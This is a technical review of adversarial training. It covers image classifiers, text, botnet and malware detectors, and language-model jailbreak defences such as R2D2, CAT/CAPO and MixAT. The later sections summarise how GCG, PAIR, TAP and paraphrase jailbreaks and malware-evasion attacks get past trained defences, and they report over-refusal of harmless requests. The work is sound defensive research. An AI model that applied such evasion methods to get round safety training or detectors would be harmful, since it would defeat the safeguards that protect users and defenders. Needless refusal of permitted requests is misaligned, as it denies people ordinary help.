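Most of the cost of white-box adversarial training comes from computing the perturbations. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which scaled PGD training to ImageNet with 53 parallel workers, estimates total training time as the clean training time multiplied by the number of attack steps. A slightly fuller count includes the weight update. If one pass means running an example forwards through the network and its gradient backwards, a clean example takes one pass and an example attacked with K steps takes K + 1. Perturbing a share f and keeping the rest clean takes, on average,

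$$f(K+1)+(1-f)=1+fK \text{ passes per example}$$

With a 10-step attack, perturbing all the data takes 11 passes per example. Perturbing half takes an average of 6.0, so training should run 1.8 times as fast. Perturbing 30% takes 4.0, for a speed-up of 2.75. Discarding the other 70% instead of keeping it clean lowers the average to 3.3 passes per original example, for a speed-up of 3.3.

Attacking the whole training set every 20 epochs to choose a new subset adds another 10/20, or 0.5, passes per example per epoch. The speed-ups in the pruning studies were still close to the simple estimate. Li and colleagues measured 3.0 and 3.45 with 30% of the data kept, and Dolatabadi and colleagues measured 2.0 for a ResNet-18 with 50% kept.

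The other studies fit less well. Ye and colleagues' loss includes a clean copy of every image, so perturbing 25% of the images should take 3.75 passes and make training 2.9 times as fast. Their training time on CIFAR-10 fell from 255.6 minutes to 198.5, a 1.3-fold speed-up, which they describe as nearly twofold.

Gupta and Narayan report larger speed-ups than this count of passes allows. An FGSM example takes two passes, so using FGSM in every third iteration averages 4/3 passes and speeds up training by at most a factor of 1.5 if all batches are the same size. Even with an extremely slow attack, the speed-up could not exceed a factor of 3, but they report 3.5 on MNIST. The adversarial batches may have been smaller, or the runs may have differed in length.

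The same arithmetic weakens one reason for using surrogate perturbations, which is shorter training time. Sitawarin and colleagues' decoupled method takes about half as long as white-box adversarial training (26T instead of 50T for fifty epochs, where T is the time for one white-box epoch). If white-box training perturbed only 30% of the images with a 10-step attack, it would take about 50T × 4/11, or 18T. The same change would shorten decoupled training less, to about 15T, because only the 16T spent on generating perturbations would shrink. Decoupled training would probably keep its advantage in clean accuracy.

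### What the tests imply for query attacks

A required share means little without the attack used to measure it. The studies used very different ones:

| Study | What varied | Attack used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | The network's own share of adversarial examples, from all to a quarter | Its own single-step examples, and 20 transfer attacks |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Number of sources, 4 to 24 | Transfer attacks from public models |
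| Losch and colleagues | Perturbed share, 10% to 100% | AutoAttack |
| Ye and colleagues | Share of each batch perturbed, 25% or 100% | 40-step PGD |
| Gupta and Narayan | Attack-prone subset or all the data | Attack at the training budget |
| Li and colleagues | Kept share, 10% to 70% | 50-step PGD, with AutoAttack at selected shares |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | Kept share, mostly 30% to 50% | Attacks similar to the training attack, and five unseen attacks |
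| Yoo and Qi | Altered texts per epoch, 0% to 100% of the training set | Their own training attack and a variant |

Yoo and Qi found that results changed little with dose across the range they tested. Only at the 20% dose did they also test TextFooler, which queries the model to learn which words most affect its confidence. Training with their main attack made TextFooler less successful in most cases, but slightly more successful against one model on Yelp reviews.

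AutoAttack gives some indirect evidence about query-based attacks on image classifiers. Its standard version includes Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries per image, and it counts an image as robust only if every attack fails. Accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under that Square Attack. The bound is 66.3% for Losch and colleagues' network with half its training images perturbed. A smaller perturbed share might be enough against query-based attacks alone, but the combined score can't show how much smaller.

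By the same reasoning, Li and colleagues' networks, trained on 30% of CIFAR-10 at a time, must keep at least 41.6% accuracy under Square Attack, assuming that their AutoAttack test used the same 8/255 budget as training. PubDef, with the same budget and perturbations of every image, keeps 8.8% after only 1,000 queries. The comparison is rough because the networks and losses differ, but such a large gap suggests that the source of the perturbations matters more than the number of images perturbed.

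The number of perturbed images also doesn't show how many different perturbations a network learns from. Losch and colleagues trained for up to 200 epochs and attacked the current weights in each one, so 15,000 images could supply 3 million perturbations. With one stored perturbation per image from each of four fixed sources, all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images supply 200,000, and these don't change as the network develops new weaknesses during training.

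## Experiments on text, network traffic and malware: training on a cheap attack, testing on a realistic one

Defenders have a stronger reason to train on a substitute attack for text, network traffic and malware than for images. A realistic attack in these areas has to keep a sentence's meaning or a program's function, which makes it slow to run and hard to build. Fast attacks ignore these limits. Training on a fast attack fully protected botnet traffic detectors, partly protected text classifiers and barely protected two Windows malware detectors. Training on faster versions of the realistic attack works much better, but much of the protection can disappear when the attacker can make new kinds of changes or runs a new search.

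### Why realistic attacks are expensive

When a fast attack alters the numbers that describe a program or a network connection, the result often doesn't match any real program or connection. For example, a traffic record might list the total bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection, and the total must equal the product of the other two. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for Android apps. An attacker can add a feature to an app by adding the code behind it, but removing a feature may break the malware. Researchers call this the inverse mapping problem, because an attacker who has found a useful change to the numbers still needs a working program that produces it.

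Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured the average time that each attack takes to make one example:

| Field | Fast attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | PWWS, 0.57 s | 3.8 |
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.70 s | 4.7 |
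| Botnet traffic | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | 22,650 |

A malware attack also takes more engineering work than PGD. PGD comes with standard software libraries, whereas someone has to design the malware attack for its domain and run it on an isolated machine.

The fast attacks produced unrealistic examples. A proofreading service filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful texts but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. None of the PGD examples satisfied the known rules for traffic records or program files, while all of the FENCE and AIMED examples did.

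TextFooler, PWWS and AIMED are query-based searches. TextFooler and PWWS use the model's outputs to find the most influential words, then replace them with synonyms. AIMED makes variants of a malware file, runs each in a sandbox to check that it still works, and submits the working ones to the classifier. A genetic algorithm then selects which variants to develop further. All three therefore test whether training on a surrogate attack stops an attacker who can query the model. FENCE does not test this, because it is a white-box attack that follows the gradient and adjusts related features together to keep the record consistent.

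### Text: swapping letters and swapping words

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews (the Rotten Tomatoes dataset), offensive tweets and news stories. They gave it one epoch of ordinary training, then four on altered texts only. The DeepWordBug attack changes letters, so "poorly" became "pKorly" in one review, while TextFooler changed the same word to "faintly". The table gives accuracy under each realistic attack.

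| Dataset | Attack in the test | No adversarial training | Trained on letter swaps | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News stories | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
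| News stories | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

Training on letter swaps helped on every dataset, but less than training on TextFooler. Against TextFooler attacks, it gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement that training on TextFooler gave. PWWS attacks are a fairer comparison because neither model had trained on them. Against those, letter-swap training gave between a third and just over half of the improvement.

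The results are probably weak because a model can learn to handle misspelled words and still misjudge a correctly spelled synonym. Stored perturbations don't explain them, since Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new examples in every epoch. A lack of searching doesn't either, since DeepWordBug also looks for the words with the most influence on the model.

When training on letter swaps was extended from 5 epochs to 20, accuracy fluctuated but never reached the level achieved with 5 epochs of training on TextFooler. Even training on TextFooler, the realistic attack, left the models vulnerable. The film-review model still misclassified 82% of TextFooler's texts.

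### Botnet traffic: full protection against a similar attack

For botnet traffic, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained neural networks to detect three botnets, called Neris, Rbot and Virut. They used five steps of PGD or FENCE in training and 100 steps of FENCE in the test, with the same perturbation budget for both attacks during training. Without adversarial training, the detectors correctly classified 0%, 84.9% and 70.8% of the altered botnet traffic. After training on PGD, all three reached 100%, the same as after training on FENCE. (The paper's discussion gives a slightly lower figure, 99.7%.)

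PGD training also reduced ordinary detection less than FENCE training did. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured detection with ROC AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random botnet record above a random normal one. On Virut, ROC AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD training and to 71.9% with FENCE training.

This is the strongest evidence for training on unrealistic examples, but the two attacks are closely related. Both PGD and FENCE follow the model's gradient, and FENCE adds rules that narrow the set of permitted changes, so the unconstrained attack covers the realistic one, as a defender would hope. The experiment doesn't show whether PGD training would also stop an attacker who queries the detector.

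### Windows malware: almost no protection

The malware target was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees and has no gradient. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network, so the defender used both a surrogate model and a surrogate attack. They also tried MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that changes the list of features, with and without rules to keep the features consistent. Each method produced examples from the same 1,500 malware files, and the researchers retrained the forest on the enlarged dataset.

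| Examples added to training | Examples that obey the feature rules | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The test used about 1,069 files, so PGD's gain of 0.58 percentage points is roughly six files. Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 changed nothing. Making the examples obey the feature rules didn't help either, and MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example, only about a fifth less than AIMED.

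Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, they never will. A fourfold increase is weak evidence for such a general claim, but nothing in the text or malware results suggests that using more of these examples would have worked.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports a similar test on a neural network that reads a Windows program as an image. The query-based attack, MalGuise, patches the places where the program calls its functions and inserts instructions that have no effect. It uses the detector's scores to choose the next patch. MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time on the undefended detector and between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time on six versions trained with PGD. These differences are small compared with the variation from month to month. The same training did reduce PGD's own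 success rate, from 100% to 12.1% in the best case with a budget of 8/255.

MalGuise already failed on most files against the undefended detector, so there was little room for improvement. In the reverse test, which gave a much clearer result, PGD succeeded 100% of the time against detectors trained with MalGuise, just as it did against the undefended one.

### Do direction and size predict what carries over?

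Dyrmishi and colleagues offer an explanation for their different results. They argue that unrealistic examples help when they move an input in the same direction as the realistic attack, by a similar amount, and by changing the same features. They measured direction with cosine similarity, as the studies of image models did, and size with a ratio they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_2}{\lVert x_{\text{near}}-x\rVert_2}$$

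Here x̂ is the altered input, and x_near is the closest unaltered example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. A value of 1 means that the altered input is as far from the original as x_near is.

| Case | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, fast attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
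| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Windows malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

Similarity was low on malware, where the training failed. Among the other five cases, neither similarity nor perturbation size distinguishes full from partial protection. Neris has the lowest similarity of the five but was fully protected. On Neris and Virut, the realistic attack moved the input about four times as far as PGD did. On text, the two attacks' perturbations were almost the same size, yet training on the fast attack helped much less.

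Even with a cosine similarity of 0.9, two changes of equal length differ by about 45% of that length, and in a space with many dimensions, that difference can point in many directions. The average similarity also doesn't show how widely the realistic examples spread. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that TextFooler's examples were more scattered than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews. But they added up the distances from the centre instead of averaging them, so producing more examples would also raise an attack's score.

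The measurements aren't comparable across fields either. For traffic and malware, the researchers compared changes to the input features. For text, they used DistilBERT's last hidden layer, just before the model chooses a label. Any successful attack has to push that layer towards the wrong label, so two successful attacks on the same sentence would probably look similar there even if they changed the words in unrelated ways.

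The aggressiveness figures for malware also contain an error. The paper reports a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, which is impossible for a non-negative ratio in a sample of a few thousand files. For AIMED, it reports a mean of 42.26 and a standard deviation of 0. The two standard deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files dominate AIMED's average, and the typical difference in size may be much smaller than the table suggests.

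The third part of the explanation, which features each attack changes, fits the botnet result well. PGD altered every feature it could, but it changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 far more than the rest. FENCE also changed that feature the most. On malware, AIMED mainly altered byte frequencies and imported system functions, whereas MoEvA2 altered only byte frequencies. PGD again changed almost every feature, yet training on it did not help, so changing the right features is not enough to make training effective.

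The malware case also differs from the others in the type of model and in the source of the PGD examples, so any of these differences could have caused the failure. To test direction and size properly, researchers would have to vary them within one field while keeping the target and the training method the same.

### Training on cheaper versions of the realistic attack

Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, kept the realistic attacks but ran them for less time. Their main target was MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. They used three attacks that preserve what the program does:

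- displacement, which moves blocks of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect
- in-place rewriting, which replaces or reorders instructions without making the file longer
- appending, which adds bytes to the end of the file, where they never run

All three attacks use the model's gradient to choose changes that make it misclassify a program. An earlier version of in-place rewriting took 4,424 seconds per program, so one epoch of training would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues limited displacement and rewriting to between one and ten passes over each program, instead of the 200 an attacker may use. They also sped up the code and ran more than 140 attacks at once.

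The table shows how often the full attacks succeeded on 100 malicious programs after one epoch of training. An attack succeeds if it lowers the program's score below the threshold at which the model flags 0.1% of harmless programs. The last column gives the share of unaltered malware that the model detects at that threshold. The rows for displacement and rewriting are averages over several limits on the number of passes.

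| Training examples | Displacement | In-place rewriting | Appending | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Random displacement | 78% | 28% | 80% | 95% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| In-place rewriting | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Appending | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| All three attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |
| Unrestricted byte changes | 67% | 22% | 54% | 86% |

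The model that best resisted displacement had trained on ten-pass examples, which reduced the attack's success from 90% to 5%. A single pass achieved most of the reduction, taking 28 seconds and lowering success to 30% on average, while ten passes took 101 seconds and lowered it to 9%.

Random changes of the same kinds were a poor substitute for guided ones. Random displacement reduced the attack's success only to 78%, and random rewriting had no effect on rewriting attacks. Random changes also saved little time, since guided displacement and appending took at most 20% longer to produce.

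Training on a small version of an attack can protect against larger versions in some settings but not in others. The attackers could lengthen a file by 1%, 3% or 5%. Training on displacement limited to 1% reduced their average success to 20%, and training on all three limits reduced it only slightly further, to 16%. In Li, Akil and Bertino's experiments with PGD, however, detectors trained at a budget of 2/255 lost most of their protection when the attacker had 8/255, and PGD then succeeded at least 76% of the time.

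Training on displacement also gave some protection against in-place rewriting, reducing its success from 26% to 15%, but training on rewriting barely affected displacement. Lucas and colleagues suggest that displacement already manipulates code in similar ways, and that its filler instructions also teach the model about misleading bytes. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference, or the one between PubDef's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sources.

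The last row shows the effect of training on unrealistic examples. Lucas and colleagues changed the most influential 1% of bytes without regard for the program's structure, so the modified programs would not run. Training on them gave some protection against all three attacks, unlike training with PGD on Dyrmishi and colleagues' random forest. It also lowered detection of ordinary malware by ten points, the largest loss in the table.

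The attacks in the table were white-box, so the results don't show how well the models would resist an attacker who can only query them. The closest evidence is a smaller test that used file changes from a black-box attack tool, such as renaming or adding sections of a program. The model trained on all three attacks correctly classified 49% of the changed programs, compared with 23% for the original model. This improvement is encouraging because the model hadn't been trained on any of these changes, but it still misclassified about half of the programs.

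### Training only on feasible changes

Realistic training examples can sometimes be made without a real program. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a model from a commercial antivirus product whose input is a report of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. They worked out that an attacker who needed to keep the malware functional could add entries of any kind to the report and replace most of them, but could not remove any.

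A reinforcement-learning agent then learned which permitted changes would fool the model. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers let the agent attack, added its altered reports to the training data and retrained the model. They edited the reports directly, which took about 45 hours. Rebuilding every altered program and running it for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years on their equipment.

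The table compares this method, AutoRobust, with gradient-based adversarial training. It gives the attacker's success rate with up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes to a report.

| Training | Malware or harmless, 1,000 changes | Malware or harmless, 2,000 changes | Malware family, 1,000 changes | Malware family, 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
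| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 99% in every case. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested the finished model by training a new attacker against it from scratch, because the old attacker's examples would have resembled those the model was trained on.

The paper includes a theorem about what such a test could guarantee. Suppose the attacker earns a reward R of 1 for evading the model and 0 for failing, and let π* be the best possible strategy with the permitted changes. Then

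$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] = \Pr[\text{evasion}] = 1-p$$

and the model is robust with probability p. This is close to a definition, and its usefulness depends on finding π*. A trained agent that never succeeds shows only that this agent found no way through. The new attacker also knew the model fully and used the same list of permitted changes as the defender, so the experiment says little about an attacker with a change that the defender had not listed.

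### The same changes, found by a different search

McFadden and colleagues tested the method of search and the list of changes separately. Their attackers add fragments of code from harmless Android apps to malware. One attacker, APG, is greedy and repeatedly adds the fragment that contributes most to lowering the malware score. The other, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning to develop a general strategy for choosing fragments. Both had the same fragments available and, in this experiment, white-box access. The researchers hardened seven detectors with each attack over 15 rounds and then measured how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over the detectors:

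| Attack used in training | Success of the learned attacker | Success of the greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62.4% | 35.6% |
| Learned | 9.9% | 16.3% |

Training on the learned attacker protected against both attackers, but training on the greedy one could make a detector look much more robust than it was. Against a random forest trained on the greedy attacker, that attacker succeeded only 7.8% of the time, but the learned attacker succeeded 77.4% of the time with the same fragments. One of the seven detectors, a linear model, gained nothing from greedy training, and its results raised both averages in the first row.

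McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. The greedy attack keeps choosing from a small set of fragments, whereas the learned attacker tries many combinations while it is still learning. The defender trains on all the successful ones. The two methods also collect their examples differently, so a difference in the number of examples may have contributed.

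The protection depended heavily on the list of fragments. In another experiment, the defender trained with half of them and the attacker gradually regained the rest, which in Dai and colleagues' terms moved the attacker outside the set that the defender trained against. The learned attacker's success rose from 8.7% to 91.3% against detectors hardened with the learned attack, and from 49.5% to 96.1% against those hardened with the greedy attack.

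McFadden and colleagues also measured how much queries add to a transfer attack. The black-box version of REPLICANT learns its strategy on a surrogate detector, then queries the target up to 20 times and sees only the labels it returns. Across 1,764 combinations of undefended surrogates and targets, it succeeded 78.8% of the time. When they instead sent the target finished examples that had fooled the surrogate, 43.3% succeeded. On average, the querying attack overtook the transferred examples within three queries, far fewer than attacks on image classifiers usually need.

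Hardening with the learned attack also helped against this query attacker. In a test on three years of newer malware, the attacker succeeded 93.9% of the time against undefended detectors and 0.4% of the time against hardened ones. But the attackers in this test kept the strategies they had learned in the training period, which probably made the defence look stronger. With a fixed strategy, the white-box attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time against the hardened detectors, compared with 9.9% in the main experiment.

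### Searching again after retraining

Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, let the attacker start over after the defender had retrained. They attacked XDA, a model that finds where each function begins and ends in a compiled program, which is an early step in many kinds of malware analysis. They compiled programs with four spare bytes after each function, then queried the model to search for four-byte patterns that would make it miss functions or report false ones.

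The researchers measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The known patterns reduced XDA's score to 0.198. Adding programs with these patterns to the training data raised it to 0.938. The researchers then repeated the search on the retrained model and found new four-byte patterns that reduced its score to 0.488. Patterns of three and eight bytes reduced it to 0.427 and 0.430, respectively.

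Retraining helped, since 0.488 is well above 0.198, but a defender who tested only the old patterns would have greatly overestimated the benefit. Retraining also lowered the score on a difficult set of ordinary programs from 0.924 to 0.810. Unlike the query attacks on images, which search separately for each input, this attack can use the same patterns on many programs, so a limit on queries per program would not stop an attacker who had already found them.

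Adversarial training can still help when the attacker runs a new search against the trained detector. Li, Akil and Bertino ran MalGuise on their undefended detector and then trained it on the files that had evaded it. These perturbations were fixed, as in decoupled training, but they came from a realistic attack. When MalGuise was run again on the trained detector, it succeeded 5.1% of the time, down from 12.9%, and detection of ordinary malware hardly changed. But each search could try only about 240 variants of a file, and the undefended detector was already hard to fool. The same attack succeeds more than 90% of the time on MalConv, so repeating the experiment there would be a more demanding test.

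## Experiments on language models trained against one automated attack

In 2024, researchers trained a language model against a single gradient-based attack. The model resisted that attack and close relatives, but attackers who reworded their prompts still succeeded about half the time. Another group trained a model on small changes to its internal representation of words, which took much less computation and also gave some protection against real prompts. Later testing revealed large gaps in both defences. The best results since then come from combining different kinds of perturbation, or from training on the output of a query-based search with a better loss.

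### What changes when the model writes text

A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) explains that jailbreaking differs from perturbing an image because the attacker can send any text, so there is no original input to stay close to and no small ε. Adversarial training therefore has to rule out certain outputs for every prompt, instead of keeping the output stable around each input.

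There is also no fixed label to check the output against, so a person or a model has to judge whether an answer complies with the harmful request. Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to do this. It agreed with human judgements 93% of the time, compared with 64% to 88% for five earlier automatic judges. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models and finds that their ranking depends on how success is measured.

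The training loss changes too. Let x̃ be a harmful request after the attack has altered it, r a refusal and h a harmful answer. A common form of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid \tilde{x}) + \log p_\theta(h\mid \tilde{x})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by refusing everything. The share of harmless requests that a model answers is therefore roughly the counterpart of a classifier's clean accuracy.

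### R2D2: training on one attack

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 against GCG, an attack that uses the target's gradients to choose tokens to append to a request. GCG took 20 minutes to attack one request on a model of R2D2's size. To save time, they kept a pool of 180 attacked requests and, at each training step, improved the appended tokens for eight of them against the current weights. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool. Training took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

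This is white-box adversarial training with a single attack. The comparison model, Zephyr 7B, started from the same base model but had no safety training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | How it finds a prompt | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients of the target | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG, transferred | Gradients of four other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Fixed templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
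| Zero-shot | A language model writes prompts without feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| Stochastic few-shot | The same, guided by the target's output probabilities | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | A language model revises prompts using the target's answers | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | A similar search that explores several branches | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP, transferred | The same kind of search, run on GPT-4 | 69.3% | 54.3% |

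R2D2 also resisted four other attacks that append optimised tokens, none of which succeeded more than 5.5% of the time. GCG itself never succeeded on short, self-contained requests, but it succeeded on 21% of requests that came with a longer passage of context.

PAIR and TAP, which query the target model, lost much less effectiveness under R2D2 than GCG did. Mazeika and colleagues note that R2D2 helped least against attacks unlike GCG, and they suggest training on several different attacks.

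Querying the target explains only part of this weakness. Prompts written without feedback rarely worked, but prompts found by searching on GPT-4 worked on R2D2 almost as often as prompts found by searching on R2D2 itself. PubDef, by contrast, resisted transferred perturbations but failed once the attacker could query it. R2D2 is vulnerable mainly to reworded requests, which GCG never produces, so an attacker can exploit this weakness without querying R2D2.

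### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models on harmful requests with slightly altered embeddings. As with PGD on an image, a perturbation budget ε limits the size of the changes, and the attack can take ten gradient steps. The altered embeddings generally don't correspond to real tokens, so users couldn't type them. This makes them a surrogate attack, like PGD examples that match no working program.

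Xhonneux and colleagues tried two losses. CAT uses the objective above, while CAPO compares the model's tendency to refuse with that of the original model and needs no ordinary conversations as training data. They estimate that R2D2 took 299 times as much computation as CAPO, assuming R2D2 was trained for 2,000 steps with 32 harmful requests per step. With the 500 steps and eight requests per step that Mazeika and colleagues describe, the ratio would be about 19.

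The test used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70.0% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5.0% | 15.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
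| Phi-3 Mini | Original | 25.0% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 65% |
| Phi-3 Mini | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5.0% | 10.0% | 99% |
| R2D2 | GCG | 0.0% | 60.0% | 42.5% |

Training on embeddings protected every model well against GCG, even though none had trained on a GCG prompt. Protection against PAIR was much less consistent. CAT nearly eliminated PAIR's success on Zephyr but made little difference on Mistral and none on Phi-3 Mini.

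The protection against GCG came from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with the same loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks as a proxy for GCG because they take less compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models, so it is weak support for using the proxy generally.

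*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It derives a bound on the error of a simplified type of language model under attacked prompts, and this bound falls as the training perturbations in embedding space get larger.

R2D2 scored low on harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote in the same imperative style as HarmBench's harmful ones. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked politely, so it had partly learned to refuse imperative sentences. In Mazeika and colleagues' earlier test of conversational ability, R2D2 scored 6.0, only slightly below the 6.5 of a comparable model.

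The Zephyr model trained on embeddings answered nearly all the harmless requests and resisted PAIR much better than R2D2 did, so refusing more requests did not make R2D2 safer against PAIR in this test. The difference in refusals was smaller on 5,700 exam questions, of which R2D2 refused 308, the embedding-trained Zephyr 217, and the original Zephyr none.

### Retests on newer models

*MixAT* (2025) tests these defences more strictly. It tries each of 40 harmful requests directly and with six attacks, and counts a request as broken if any of the seven succeeds. It also introduces a training method that perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests, after first paraphrasing the requests in half of the training batches.

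The table gives results for Zephyr and Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model in the study. The last column uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal.

| Model | Training perturbations | PAIR success | GCG success | At least one success | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | GCG (R2D2) | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
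| Zephyr 7B | Embeddings | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | Paraphrases | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | Both combined | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 97.5% | 70.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Embeddings | 65.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Paraphrases | 92.5% | 80.0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Both combined | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

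By this measure, R2D2 and the embedding-trained Zephyr were almost equally vulnerable. Whether one defence looks broader than the other depends heavily on the test. PAIR succeeded on R2D2 60% of the time in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments and 7.5% here. Differences in the model that writes the prompts, the number of queries or the chat format could explain the gap. PAIR is less standardised than an image attack like PGD, so a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

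The combined method's advantage is evidence that the range of attacks covered in training matters. Models trained only on embeddings remained vulnerable to rewording, and those trained only on paraphrases remained vulnerable to GCG. Combining the two in the same example also worked better than alternating between them. On Zephyr, the overall attack success rate was 15% when they were combined and 22.5% when they alternated; on Llama 3 8B, the rates were 25% and 37.5%.

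The combined method made three of the four main models refuse more than half of the XSTest requests. An operator might find that unacceptable, but the refusals don't explain the whole gain in robustness. Qwen2.5 32B answered slightly more of the harmless requests after combined training than after embedding training, and at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of harmful requests, compared with 82.5% after embedding training.

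*MixAT* also compares fresh perturbations with stored ones. When all the training attacks came from the original model, the overall attack success rate rose from 12.5% (15% in the main results table) to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. Training on stored attacks still helped, but training on attacks against the model's current weights helped more.

Adversarial training may need varied requests as well as varied attacks. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report that adversarially trained models still fail when someone rewrites a harmful request in another ordinary form. They argue that the training prompts cover too few of the ways people write. Their method uses another language model to generate more varied prompts and responses, then adds embedding perturbations. It made models substantially more robust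 than earlier methods did.

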